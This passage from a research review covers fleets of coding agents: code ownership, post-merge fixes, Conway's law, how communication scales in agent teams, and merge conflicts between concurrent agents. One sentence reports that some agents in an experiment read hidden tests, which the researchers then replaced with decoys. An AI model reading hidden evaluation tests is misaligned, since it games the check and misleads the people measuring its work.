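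The engineers at Office did not need an owner to write all of the code as long as an expert approved each change. Bird and colleagues drew a similar conclusion and recommended that reviewers look more closely at changes from minor contributors. The advice works because minor contributors make only some of the changes. When every agent session is a minor contributor, reviewers would have to look closely at every change, and they don't have the time.

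Many projects already merge agents' work with little human attention. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a count by Duma and colleagues in which 61.4 percent of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review.

An agent can review and approve a change, but its approval may not be worth as much as an expert's. Srinivasan and colleagues tested dedicated reviewers, coding agents that reviewed one another, and a manager that reviewed everything. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap between teams and single agents, even when reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. The reviewers ran the same model as the agents they checked, and each looked at one module's work at a time. The lead, which succeeded more often, had the finished program and permission to change it.

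A fleet can replace part of an owner's approval with automatic checks. These work well for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a change adds a forbidden dependency, but not for judgments such as whether a shop should round tax differently. A named person probably still has to approve changes to modules where such judgments are common or mistakes are expensive, like billing.

### Answering for failures

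When code fails, somebody has to notice, repair it and bear the consequences. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied the repairs by looking for pull requests that fixed earlier merged ones within 30 days in popular open-source projects. Two people checked a sample of the matches, and a language model whose judgments agreed well with theirs checked the rest.

Of the 4,505 agent pull requests followed for the full 30 days, 4.5 percent needed a fix. Over a shorter period that covered both agents and people, 3.7 percent of agents' pull requests and 2.3 percent of people's needed one. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The comparison did not adjust for the size of the changes.

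When an agent's work needed a fix, the same agent opened the fix 69.6 percent of the time, a person 27.4 percent, and another agent 3 percent. When a person's pull request needed a fix, a person opened it 89.1 percent of the time. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues conclude that owners still fix their own code, but that the owner is now an agent.

The agent is an "owner" only in a loose sense. "The same agent" means the same product, such as GitHub Copilot, and the session that fixed the mistake had no memory of the one that made it. The figure may mostly reflect developers continuing to use the tool they already have. Studies that tracked individual people found that developers fix about half of their own defects, and the main reason they gave was a sense of responsibility for their code. A coding agent, by contrast, starts on a fix because a person or an automatic trigger gives it the task.

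Sawada and colleagues seem to show the opposite. In their sample, people made 83.2 percent of the later commits to files agents had created, and 93.0 percent of those to files people had created. But they counted all commits over at least six months, while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted only fixes within 30 days. They also identified agents by account name, so an agent working under a developer's account counted as a person, and they excluded Codex for that reason. Both groups used the AIDev pull requests, which end in July 2025, so neither result shows how a fleet would divide its repairs today.

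Agents can thus do the repairs, but they can't bear the consequences. If the shop refunds customers twice, it loses the money, and the session that wrote the code is over. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite two relevant studies from 2026. Treude found that agents' terms of service consistently make the user legally responsible for the generated code, and Seo, Deldari and Mentis found that developers feel less ownership of code the more independently the agent works. So as agents work more independently, developers feel less ownership of code they are still legally responsible for.

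Only a person or an organisation can fill this role, so a fleet needs named people more than a small team does, because everyone on a small team knows who wrote the billing code. At the shop, one developer might be answerable for each module, with the right to refuse changes and enough time to read the important ones. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, among an agent's pull requests in the same repository that touched equally many files, one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix after the merge. A sensible place for the responsible developer to start reading is therefore the changes that took many commits for the number of files they touched.

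## Conway's law and the match between teams and code

Even if every module has someone responsible for it, the modules still have to work together. At the small shop, whoever is responsible for orders and whoever is responsible for billing must agree on what the orders module sends to charge a card and what it gets back. Conway's law is the claim that a system's structure copies the communication structure of the organisation that designed it. It rests on the idea that people who do not communicate cannot reach such agreements.

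### Conway's argument

Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, drew a system and the organisation behind it as two networks. The points of the system's network are subsystems, and a line joins two subsystems that work together through an interface. The points of the organisation's network are design groups, and a line joins two groups that communicate. The argument has four steps:

1. Every subsystem has a group that designed it, and one group may have designed several.
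2. Two subsystems that work together need an interface that both designs respect.
3. The two groups must have negotiated that interface, so they must have communicated.
4. Two subsystems that do not work together gave their groups nothing to negotiate, so no line joins those groups.

If each subsystem has its own group, the organisation's network is identical to the system's. If one group designs several subsystems, the organisation's network is a simplified copy of the system's, with those subsystems merged into one point.

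The argument also implies that groups that cannot communicate cannot produce a design that needs an interface between them, because they cannot agree on one. Unless its communication is completely flexible, Conway wrote, an organisation "will stamp out an image of itself in every design it produces". Suppose two companies write the shop's discounts and billing modules, and their programmers never speak. The billing module could get the amount a customer paid from the discounts module, but only if the companies agreed on how to request it. The billing programmers will probably write their own copy of the discount calculation instead.

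Conway's evidence was a few anecdotes. In one, a research company assigned five people to write one compiler and three to write another, and the first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three. Conway later recalled that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected the paper because he had not proved his thesis. The trade magazine *Datamation* published it, and Fred Brooks gave the law its name in *The Mythical Man-Month*.

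The third step is the weakest. Conway put "proof" in quotation marks and admitted in a note that the claim might be trivial, depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation. If reading a colleague's code counts, the law is nearly true by definition, but if only conversation counts, it fails whenever a programmer learns an interface from its documentation. The definition matters for fleets because Carlini's agents exchanged information only through the repository. *The Specification Gap* (2026) adapts the law by treating the set of agents as the organisation and their shared specification as its communication.

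### Whether structures match

People use the name "Conway's law" for three claims: that a program's structure matches the structure of the organisation that built it, that projects get better results when the two match, and that managers can get the design they want by arranging teams to fit it. Most of the evidence concerns the first claim.

*Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) compared large open-source projects, whose volunteers work for different employers in different countries, with products that do the same job but were built by small, dedicated teams, mostly inside one company. If a program's structure matches that of the organisation that builds it, the scattered volunteers should produce programs whose parts depend less on one another.

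The researchers measured this with propagation cost, the average share of a program's files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through a chain of calls. They counted each file as affected by its own changes. If we treat the small shop's three modules as files, a change to users could affect all three, a change to billing could affect billing and orders, and a change to orders could affect only orders. That makes 6 of 9 possible effects, or 67 percent. Once the account page makes users call orders, a change to any module could affect all three, and the propagation cost is 100 percent.

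| Type of product | Open-source project | Dedicated team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial management | 7.7% | 47.1% |
| Word processor | 8.3% | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | 23.6% | 54.3% |
| Operating system (Linux and Solaris) | 7.2% | 22.6% |
| Operating system (Linux and XNU) | 7.2% | 24.8% |
| Database | 11.3% | 43.2% |

The open-source program had the lower propagation cost in every pair, by a factor of 2.3 to 6.1. The spreadsheet was the most entangled of the open-source programs and had the smallest community, with 19 contributors against 138 for the financial program. That fits the hypothesis, though it is a single case.

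The sample is small because companies rarely show researchers their code. For some pairs, MacCormack and colleagues had to use the first public release of a program that began inside a company. They also chose only large, successful open-source projects. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, and others have suggested that open-source development needs a modular program to succeed. If so, the entangled projects may have failed before anyone could sample them, in which case the organisation did not produce the structure. The researchers compared kinds of organisation and did not record who talked to whom.

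*The Mirroring Hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 studies from software and other industries. Among those that looked for a match between organizational and technical structure in firms and industries, 70 percent found strong evidence of one, 22 percent partial evidence and 8 percent none. Among studies of open collaborative projects, most of which develop software, 56 percent did not support the hypothesis.

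This need not contradict the result for the paired products, because the two kinds of study test different things. MacCormack and colleagues tested whether loosely organised communities write more modular programs. Most studies of a single project test whether the people whose parts depend on one another also have ties, such as regular contact or a shared employer. Volunteers can write a modular program and still change two interdependent parts of it without ever talking. Colfer and Baldwin explain this by arguing that digital tools offer other ways to coordinate. In an earlier version of the review (2010), they called one of these "actionable transparency", which means roughly that everyone can see the design and act on it. A repository open to every agent in a fleet offers something very similar.

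### Whether a match improves results

Socio-technical congruence is the degree to which people whose code is interdependent also communicate with each other. Cataldo and colleagues turned it into a number in 2006:

congruence = pairs who needed to coordinate and did ÷ pairs who needed to coordinate

Each of the shop's three modules depends on or serves the other two, so if each has its own developer, all three pairs of developers need to coordinate. If the orders developer talks to both colleagues but they never talk to each other, congruence is 2 ÷ 3, or 67 percent. Cataldo and colleagues studied a company project and found that developers finished tasks faster when their communication matched the dependencies in the code. In a car project, subsystems had higher quality when their teams' communication matched the technical interfaces, according to a study by Gokpinar and colleagues that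 MacCormack and colleagues describe.

Other results are weaker. *Identifying Coordination Problems in Software Development* (Amrit, van Hillegersberg and Kumar, 2012) summarises a study in which Kwan and colleagues compared a weighted congruence measure with build success, meaning whether the changed code could be assembled into a working program. They found little relation for most builds. They attributed this to the developers, who worked at different sites, coordinating by means other than direct communication.

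Nagappan, Murphy and Basili related measures of Microsoft's organisation to failures in Windows. One measure, organisational code ownership, describes how diverse the contributors to a piece of code are. According to Amrit and colleagues, Nagappan's team expected very diverse contributions to bring more defects through poor synchronisation, mismatched parts and broken builds. Wikipedia's *Conway's law* lists the study as support for the law, but the study is mainly about software quality, not whether Windows copied the organisation's structure. Like Bird and colleagues' finding about minor contributors, it concerns who changes a component and leaves cause and effect in doubt.

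The largest test, *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* (Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues, 2021), examined 25 open-source projects, many of them more than ten years old. The researchers took dependencies between files from the code and communication from mailing lists and issue trackers. They measured congruence by counting how often two developers who worked on the same file, or on two related files, had also communicated. Congruence had no relation to the number of bugs or to churn, the amount of code that developers change. The researchers found the same result when they compared congruence with later and with earlier bugs and churn. Any effect they might have missed would be orders of magnitude smaller than that of other factors.

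Mauerer and colleagues leave open whether congruence affects outcomes they didn't measure, such as the speed Cataldo and colleagues measured. They leave open whether it matters between whole teams and modules rather than between individuals and files. Private conversations would also be missing from public records. Still, the result means a fleet's owner should not expect fewer bugs merely from making agents with related files talk to each other.

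A close match between teams and design can also do harm. Colfer and Baldwin describe a trap in which a firm organises itself around its current design and then fails to notice a better way of putting the parts together. Henderson and Clark found this in 1990 among makers of photolithography equipment, which prints circuits onto chips. The leading firms lost their position each time a new generation of equipment connected the components differently. Colfer and Baldwin recommend that, where technology changes quickly, people know about more of the system than they work on.

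### Whether teams can be arranged to obtain a design

Conway recommended organising a design effort according to the need for communication, and keeping the organisation flexible because the first design is almost never the best. *Team Topologies* (Skelton and Pais, 2019), as summarised in Agile Coaching Cards' *Conway's Law*, goes further and argues that companies should choose their team structures to get the architecture they want. For instance, a company that wants one coherent platform would set up a platform team.

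This claim has the least evidence behind it. MacCormack and colleagues, Cataldo and colleagues, and Mauerer and colleagues all observed existing organisations, and none of them assigned teams to different structures and compared the resulting programs. Colfer and Baldwin point out that the hypothesis leaves open whether a firm's structure shapes its product or the reverse, and that firms can deliberately build modular products without dividing themselves in the same way. The advice may still be sound, but reorganising a company just to test it is too expensive. Reorganising a fleet takes a few lines of configuration, so the claim is much easier to test on agents.

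### Channels in a growing team

Conway also explained why the structure of large systems falls apart. Their designers assign too many people, communication between so many people breaks down, and the system reflects the breakdown. In a team of n people, each can talk to n − 1 others. Multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so the number of possible channels is

n(n − 1) ÷ 2

Four agents have 6 pairwise communication channels, eight have 28 (8 × 7 ÷ 2), and sixteen have 120. Doubling the team roughly quadruples the channels but at best doubles the work the team can do. If everyone had to talk to everyone else, a growing team would eventually spend most of its time talking. Human organisations avoid this by restricting who talks to whom, which, by Conway's argument, also restricts what they can design.

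Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, measured how much of this happens in teams of agents. They recorded 1,902 runs in which up to 16 copies of Claude Code, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked together on small programming tasks, and used a fixed set of tests to judge whether each team had succeeded. They logged the messages between agents and, with a few gaps, the files agents read and wrote.

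The teams worked on two kinds of task. In the distributed task, the team had to write one function that processes a list of orders, and each agent held only part of the specification, such as the discount rule or the rule for rejecting invalid orders. In the chained task, the program was a series of steps, and each agent wrote one or more consecutive steps that used the previous step's output.

On the distributed task, teams of two, four and eight agents sent an average of 6.1, 28.5 and 71.3 messages per run. On the chained task, messages grew in proportion to team size raised to the power of 1.92, so doubling the team multiplied them by about 3.8. This is close to the growth in the number of channels between agents. But most of the growth in messages came from agents contacting one another for the first time, early in the run. On the distributed task, messages per channel fell from 6.1 in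 teams of two to 2.5 in teams of eight.

On a longer chain with sixteen steps, the number of messages stopped growing beyond eight agents. Teams of four sent 21.4 messages per run, teams of eight sent 47.0 and teams of sixteen sent 46.8. The largest teams had switched from mostly messaging one colleague to mostly broadcasting to the whole team. Broadcasts rose from 12.3 per run with eight agents to 34.0 with sixteen, while messages to one colleague fell from 34.6 to 12.2.

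The communication load may still have grown with team size, because a broadcast counts as one message even though every other agent may read it. If every agent read every broadcast, eight agents would have received about 121 messages per run in total (34.6 + 12.3 × 7) and sixteen about 522 (12.2 + 34.0 × 15), all taking up space in their context windows.

Overstaffing also affected the distributed task, which had only four parts. In teams of eight, half the agents had no part of the specification. Those agents sent 62 percent of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything. Conway suspected that the most common cause of bad designs was a design organisation that needed something to do.

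### The work determines who talks to whom

To see which channels lasted, Destefanis and Aste counted two agents as connected if either had messaged the other at least twice. On the distributed task, where every agent needed the whole specification, the average agent in a team of eight had 5.5 lasting connections out of a possible 7. On the chained task, the average was 3.0, because each agent mainly had to agree with its neighbours in the chain. In teams of sixteen working on the longer chain, the average was 0.28 out of 15.

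The agents' communication therefore matched the dependencies in the task, as Colfer and Baldwin would predict for a firm. But the cause ran in the opposite direction from Conway's law, because Destefanis and Aste had divided the program in advance and the agents' communication adapted to that division. A company's lines of communication may be years old when it starts a new product, while a fleet forms new ones in every run, and these can follow whatever structure the task already has.

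The agents could also coordinate through shared files. When Destefanis and Aste required this on the distributed task, agents wrote about 25 percent fewer tokens in teams of four and 42 percent fewer in teams of eight, because an agent can write a file once for everybody. On the chained task, the same rule made agents write 17 percent more tokens in teams of four and 10 percent more in teams of eight, because they were already passing their work on through files and the rule only added more files.

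Telling one agent that it was the coordinator made no reliable difference. Messages did not become more concentrated on that agent, and the team's success rate did not consistently improve, even when two agents held contradictory rules and somebody had to choose between them. Some agents in the main runs had read the hidden tests, but 244 further runs that replaced those tests with decoys gave the same results for coordinators and shared files. The coordinator had only a sentence in its instructions and no extra powers, whereas the safety lead that helped in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment had a specific duty and the power to act on it.

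These numbers come from one model and two families of artificial tasks, and they vary a great deal between sessions. In one setup of the distributed task, teams given identical instructions averaged 31.4 messages per run in one session and 2.0 in another.

Models also differ in how much they gain from communicating. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave groups of five identical agents a message board and told them it existed, but not to use it. Each agent had to predict the output of unknown mathematical functions from a few observations, and all five worked on the same functions. Only three of the 13 models improved their scores substantially by using the board. Google's Argon 4 rose from 0.629 to 0.943 out of a maximum of 1, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gained about 0.1 each. Others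 wrote messages without gaining much, and three of Anthropic's four models wrote nothing. The researchers also cite CooperBench, a benchmark of coding tasks for cooperating agents, where communication brought no reliable improvement.

### A rounding rule with no owner

One of Destefanis and Aste's tasks was a chain of eight steps that calculates invoices. Teams of two and teams of four agents each succeeded in nine of ten runs. Teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed in all ten because of an interface between two agents.

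Every failure concerned rounding. Suppose an invoice lists three items with a tax of 33.4 cents each. If the program rounds each item's tax, the total tax is 99 cents, but if it adds the exact amounts and rounds once, the total is 100 cents. The specification required rounding once at the end, so the seventh step had to pass on the tax unrounded and the eighth had to round all the figures. In the smaller teams, one agent wrote both steps and knew the whole rule. In the teams of eight, a different agent wrote each step and knew only its own half of the rule, and no agent was responsible for making the two steps work together.

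The agents discussed rounding in all ten runs and exchanged more messages than the teams of four, so they did not fail for lack of communication. Conway argued that two groups must communicate before they can agree on an interface, but communication doesn't guarantee agreement. A congruence measure based only on who talked to whom could give such a team a high score.

This was one task and one model, and a stronger model might settle the question in a single message. But it suggests that in a fleet, the agent that writes one side of a delicate interface should also write the other side, or at least be responsible for checking that the two fit. At the shop, tax calculation and invoice printing would go to the same agent even though they look like two tasks.

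### Human memory and the case for teams

Wang and colleagues object to organising agents like human teams at all. They extend their argument about modules to companies, which they say split into teams because nobody can keep a whole large system in mind. They see microservices, programs built as many small independent services, as an attempt to put boundaries where teams could no longer communicate well. They argue that agents' main problem is a lack of long-term memory, which human job titles and handovers would not solve, and that agents would lose information by adopting them.

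Research on human organisations partly supports this. Colfer and Baldwin explain that matching an organisation's structure to its system's structure saves scarce mental capacity, and they note that simple systems don't need this because people can understand them as a whole. A program that fits comfortably in an agent's context window may be simple in this sense. Several of the causes Conway gives are also specifically human. He says that groups rarely alter their own designs to suit other groups, and that managers hire too many people because their prestige depends on their budgets, an incentive agents don't have.

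The experiments with agents also give little reason to divide small tasks. Only the teams with fewer agents handled rounding correctly. In *Collaborative LLM Agents for C4 Software Architecture Design Automation* (2025), a group of agents that discussed its work produced broader and more complex architecture models than a single agent did, but the single agent's were clearer, more consistent and more feasible. The language models in that experiment are now old, and the agents described architectures rather than writing code.

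Wang and colleagues give an example in which a product manager agent misreads a vague request, and architect, developer and tester agents then carry out the mistake perfectly. A single agent could misread the same request, though, and their position paper includes no experiment showing that roles make this more likely. They also concede that human-like roles help people understand what agents are doing and hold somebody accountable.

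They propose that agents coordinate by leaving information in their shared environment for later agents to find and use. Biologists call this stigmergy. Carlini's agents did a simple version of it when they claimed tasks by adding text files to the repository. Destefanis and Aste found that shared files saved tokens when many agents needed the same information, which supports the idea for that kind of work. But requiring teams to use files did not reliably raise their success rate, and on chained tasks it only made the work more expensive.

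The argument against copying human organisation is strongest when the program is small enough for one agent to read. Once a program exceeds the context window, or its owner wants to work faster than one agent can, several agents have to share the work. Each then sees only part of the program, so, like people, they have to agree on interfaces. They need some way to reach that agreement, but it doesn't have to include a human team's meetings, ranks or job titles.

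### An experiment on fleets

No published study seems to have tested whether a fleet's communication shapes the structure of its code, so whether Conway's law applies to fleets is an open question. Destefanis and Aste measured communication in detail, but they fixed the division of work themselves and did not analyze the structure of the finished programs. Part of what causes the effect in human teams is present in fleets, since agents that share work also have to agree on interfaces.

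An experiment could have eight agents build the small shop's program from a list of sixteen features, such as discounts, refunds and gift cards. The agents would decide how to divide the program into modules. In half of the runs, any agent could message any other. In the other half, the agents would work in two groups of four and could message only within their group, which would close 16 of the 28 channels between pairs of agents. The model, the features and everything else would stay the same.

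The researchers would have to assign features to agents at random. Refunds depend on discounts however the fleet communicates, so the researchers would need some runs where one group gets both features and others where different groups get them. If Conway's law applies, the refund code will usually call the discount code when one group writes both. When different groups write them, the refund code will more often contain its own copy of the discount calculation, and the finished program will tend to divide into two parts that match the groups. If the program has the same structure in both cases, the lack of messages between the groups did not affect it.

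A second comparison would address the ambiguity in Conway's third step. Agents can learn an interface by reading code as well as by asking, so in half of the divided fleets each group would see the other's code while working, and in the other half only when the program is assembled. If the split appears only when agents cannot read each other's code, then agents in a fleet coordinate through the repository as people in a company do through conversation.

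For each program, the researchers would count duplicated functions and dependencies between features built by the same group and by different groups, and they would measure propagation cost. They would need many repetitions and several models, including some that benefit from messages and some that do not.

Researchers could then use the finished programs to test the other two claims. To find out whether a match helps, they would have new agents make changes that involve both halves of each program and compare how often the agents succeed. To find out whether controlling communication is a useful way to get a design, they would arrange the groups around the modules they want and compare the result with that of a fleet that can communicate freely but has the same modules described in its instruction file. If the written description works as well, there is no reason to restrict which agents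 can communicate.

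## Conflicts between simultaneous edits

Even when agents divide their work sensibly, their edits can conflict, because each agent edits a copy of the program that lacks the others' unfinished changes. Git detects only some of these conflicts.

### Textual, build and semantic conflicts

The small shop's billing module has a function that charges a customer an amount in dollars, and the orders module calls it at checkout. Suppose two agents start from the same version and rewrite the same line of the checkout code, one to subtract a discount and the other to subtract a gift card balance. Git reports a merge conflict, which researchers call a textual conflict.

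Suppose the first agent makes the charging function require a currency and updates every existing call, while the second adds gift cards, including a call in another file that omits the currency. Git merges the edits because they don't overlap. In a language that checks calls at compile time, the merged program then fails to build, which is called a build conflict.

The damage is harder to spot if the first agent instead makes the function take cents, to avoid rounding errors, and updates every existing call. The second agent's new call still passes 50 for a $50 gift card, so customers pay 50 cents. Each change is correct on its own and passes its own tests, the two merge without conflict, and the program runs. Only a test that buys a gift card through the real charging function in the merged code would catch the fault.

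A semantic conflict occurs when two changes merge without a textual conflict but break the program when combined. Build conflicts are the easiest semantic conflicts to find, so researchers often count them separately.

### Why private copies only postpone conflicts

Most fleets give each agent its own copy of the repository, as Carlini's did. In a shared folder, one agent could overwrite a file that another was editing, or its tests could fail because of another agent's half-finished change. Private copies prevent this, but they go out of date as soon as another agent merges its work. The gift card conflict exists as soon as both changes do, but it stays hidden until somebody combines them and runs the right test.

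While a conflict goes unresolved, both sides keep building on incompatible assumptions. In *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks*, Brun, Holmes and colleagues (2013) traced textual conflicts in nine open-source projects back to the point where the two lines of development first clashed. Conflicts lasted an average of 3.2 days before somebody resolved them. The median was 0.7 days, so a few very long conflicts, including one of 334 days, raised the average.

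Brun and colleagues argue that conflicts are easier to fix while developers still remember their changes. In a fleet, the session that made a change has often ended by the time of the merge, so the agent that resolves the conflict has to infer the purpose of both changes from the code and the commit messages.

### How often people's merges fail

*Parallel changes in large-scale software development* (Perry, Siy and Votta, 2001), the classic study of simultaneous work, followed part of Lucent's 5ESS telephone switch, apparently the same software that Eick and colleagues analyzed. According to *Mining Change and Version Management Histories to Evaluate an Analysis Tool* (Shao, Khurshid and Perry, 2006), the study found that different developers changed the same file within a day of each other in 12.5 percent of all changes. Among changes that different developers made within 24 hours of each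 other, 3 percent physically overlapped.

The researchers also measured the largest number of modifications in progress on a single day for each file. Files with a higher maximum had more faults, even after the researchers accounted for age, size and number of changes. Shao and colleagues call parallel changes a significant cause of faults, but the data show a correlation, and a file that many people need to change at once may also be unusually difficult.

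Brun and colleagues repeated the merges that developers had made in Git's own repository and eight of the most active projects on GitHub. Git could not combine the two sides in 16 percent of cases. In the three projects whose tests the researchers could run, another 1 percent of merges combined cleanly but did not build, and 6 percent built but failed the tests.

So Git failed to detect about a third of all conflicts. By the paper's own percentages, about 7 of every 83 clean merges, or 8 percent, broke something, although one sentence in the paper says a third did. The true share is probably higher than 8 percent, since tests miss some faults.

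Other researchers report similar rates of textual conflict. *On the Nature of Merge Conflicts* (Never Work in Theory, 2021) summarises a study of 2,731 open-source Java projects by Ghiotto and colleagues. They cite earlier reports that 10 to 20 percent of merges conflict, and in five projects the rates ranged from 8 to 21 percent. Zimmermann found rates of 23 to 47 percent in four older projects, and Brun and colleagues attribute these higher rates partly to weaker merging software.

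### Conflicts among agents' pull requests

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, tested whether agents' pull requests conflicted with the main version of the code. From 932,791 pull requests in the AIDev collection, they kept the 142,652 that were open or had been closed without merging. They could simulate a merge for 107,026 of these, and 27.7 percent of those merges had a textual conflict.

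That rate describes pull requests that nobody had merged. Conflicts are one reason people abandon pull requests, so the rate for all agents' pull requests is probably lower. The measured rate ranged from 15.4 percent for GitHub Copilot to 32.3 percent for OpenAI's Codex, but the products may have received different work. Larger pull requests had conflicts more often, with a rate of 9.9 percent in the group that typically changed 2 lines and nearly 30 percent in the group that typically changed 25.

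For fleets, it matters more whether agents' changes conflict with one another. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, found that 79.4 percent of agents' pull requests in a sample of 2,807 repositories were open at the same time as another agent's pull request. They merged one pair of simultaneously open pull requests from each of 716 repositories. About 42 percent of the resulting conflicts were more than overlapping edits, because either one agent had deleted a file that the other changed or both had created different versions of the same new file.

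| Study | Changes that researchers combined | What counts as a conflict | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brun and colleagues | Two lines of work that people later merged | Git can't combine them | 16% |
| Brun and colleagues, three projects | The same | They merge, but the build or tests fail | 7% |
| Ogenrwot and Businge | An agent's unmerged pull request and the main version | Git can't combine them | 27.7% |
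| Xu and colleagues | Two open pull requests by the same agent product | Git can't combine them | 19.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | Two open pull requests by different agent products | Git can't combine them | 41.7% |

These rates don't establish that agents' edits conflict more often than people's, because the researchers sampled different things. Brun and colleagues counted only merges that people completed, while Ogenrwot and Businge counted only pull requests that nobody merged. The agent studies also counted only textual conflicts, not semantic ones.

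The gap between the last two rows is also doubtful. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026), by the same researchers, compares the two kinds of pair within the 60 repositories that had both. The rates were 28.3 percent for one product and 43.3 percent for two, a difference that could be due to chance.

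They also found that in 79 of the 167 conflicts, the two pull requests had not changed any of the same files. Suppose an agent at the shop starts a branch on Monday and edits only billing. On Tuesday, somebody merges a different change to the same billing code into the main version. On Wednesday, a second agent starts a branch from the main version and edits only users. The second agent's branch contains Tuesday's change, so merging the two agents' branches causes a conflict in billing, even though the second agent never edited it.

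Subramanian and colleagues could rebuild 48 of these 79 pairs from a common starting point, and all 48 then merged cleanly. Much of the measured conflict therefore comes from branches that have fallen behind, and an agent can often avoid it by updating its branch more frequently.

### Two agents with overlapping features

Field data show how often changes conflict, but not whether agents could have prevented the conflicts. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents had to add one small feature each, working in separate copies of the same code. The researchers had checked that the two features could work in the same program, but adding them usually required edits to the same places. The agents could message each other at any time, and each message appeared in the recipient's prompt at its next step. The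 researchers then merged the two changes and ran the tests for both features.

Pairs of GPT-5 agents succeeded on 28 percent of the tasks, while a single GPT-5 agent that built both features succeeded on 48 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26 and 47 percent. On 46 tasks, increasing the number of agents from two to four reduced the success rate from 68.6 to 30.0 percent.

Messages between paired agents made textual conflicts less common, but they mostly prevented conflicts that a simple tool could resolve anyway. With an ordinary Git merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 20.4 percent of tasks with messages and 13.9 percent without. The researchers then tried to repair the failed merges, first by keeping both sides' lines and then with a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. After that, both groups succeeded on 27.9 percent.

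Khatua and colleagues attribute this to what the agents discussed. Agents agreed on where each would edit, but often not on what the code should do. In one task, two agents had to add options to the same function in a Python library, one to distinguish capital letters and the other to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. They never agreed on whether the first option should be on by default, and the second agent reported the wrong setting. The prompt may have encouraged the focus on line numbers, since it told agents to avoid merge conflicts by agreeing on exact line ranges.

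Even a merge that reports no conflicts can lose an agent's work. In another task, one agent added functions for registering text filters to a module while the other rewrote a class in the same file. The second agent expected the changes to merge cleanly, and the merge reported no conflicts. But the rewrite had replaced the region that held the first agent's functions, so the merged file lacked them, and the program failed when the tests tried to load one.

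### Stale knowledge and finished changes

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, isolate the effect of out-of-date knowledge. They count a conflict only when a test passes with each change alone and fails with both together. This definition excludes faults that one change causes by itself and misses conflicts that no test covers.

In one illustration, an agent speeds up price lookups by caching recent prices, and makes the existing update function clear the cached price. Another agent, working from the old code, adds a function that updates many prices at once and writes directly to the database. After the merge, a product whose price has dropped from 100 to 80 can still show 100. Neither agent changed the name or inputs of any existing function. The first agent's change requires every price update to clear the cache, and the second agent could not have known that.

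In the main experiment, a script changed one of 12 helper functions in Django, a widely used web framework. It renamed the function, added a required input or changed what the function returned. An agent running GPT-5.5 wrote new code that used the helper as it had been before the change. All the changes merged cleanly, but 105 of 108 runs failed. When the agent also received a short message describing the finished change, 89 of 108 runs avoided the failure. In a simpler setup, agents that saw the changed code itself before they started made no mistakes with renamed functions or new inputs, and very few with changed return values.

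The 97 percent failure rate does not measure how often such conflicts happen, because Xia and colleagues built every task to contain one. They also had agents redo 417 pairs of real Django pull requests that had touched the same file, and only 1 of 834 runs had a conflict of this kind. But those pull requests had already passed human review, and the researchers had discarded pairs that did not merge cleanly. The rate for a fleet presumably lies between these extremes, and nobody has measured it.

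Their first analysis had found many more conflicts in the Django pairs because the researchers ran both tasks' tests on the combined code but only its own task's tests on each change alone. A change that broke the other task's tests by itself therefore looked like a conflict. Measuring semantic conflicts in a fleet requires running the same tests on each change alone and on the combined code.

### Sending messages or waiting for finished code

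Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, directly compared letting agents exchange messages with letting them see each other's finished work. They built 155 tasks in which two people, unaware of each other, each give their own agent a request. In the contradictory tasks, the obvious solutions clash but a more careful design satisfies both requests. For example, one person asks for a sort that ignores capitalization, and the other asks for an option to sort in descending order. In the complementary tasks, the two pieces of code have to work together, which fails if, for example, one supplies a list and the other expects a different format. A run succeeds only if the final program meets both requests.

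Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. Costs are price-weighted token counts, relative to a single agent that received both requests.

| Arrangement | Success, contradictory | Success, complementary | Cost, contradictory | Cost, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second agent starts from the first one's finished code | 54% | 77% | 1.18 | 1.12 |
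| Both at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 | 1.14 |
| Both at once, told that the other exists | 26% | 60% | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Both at once, with messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Both at once, with messages at fixed checkpoints | 22% | 71% | 1.63 | 1.43 |
| Both at once, with messages and the other's request | 56% | 83% | 2.74 | 1.31 |

On contradictory tasks, having agents work in turn more than tripled the success rate with almost the same number of tokens, while messages alone helped little and used more tokens. The best messaging setup, which sent checkpoint messages through a separate message store, reached 32 and 77 percent. With so few tasks, the smaller differences may be due to chance. But six other combinations of agent software and open-weight models, tested on all 155 tasks, showed the same pattern. On contradictory tasks, their success rate averaged 19 percent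 when agents worked at the same time, 24 percent when they also exchanged messages, and 60 percent when they worked in turn, the same as a single agent.

Agents read many messages too late. They usually sent messages before editing but read them mainly at the start and end of their work. Recipients never read about a third of the messages, and read only 21 to 23 percent before their first edit. Even so, 59 percent of the conversations about contradictory tasks reached a concrete agreement. Some of those runs still failed because the agents wrote the agreed design with different variable names, or because each left the merging to the other.

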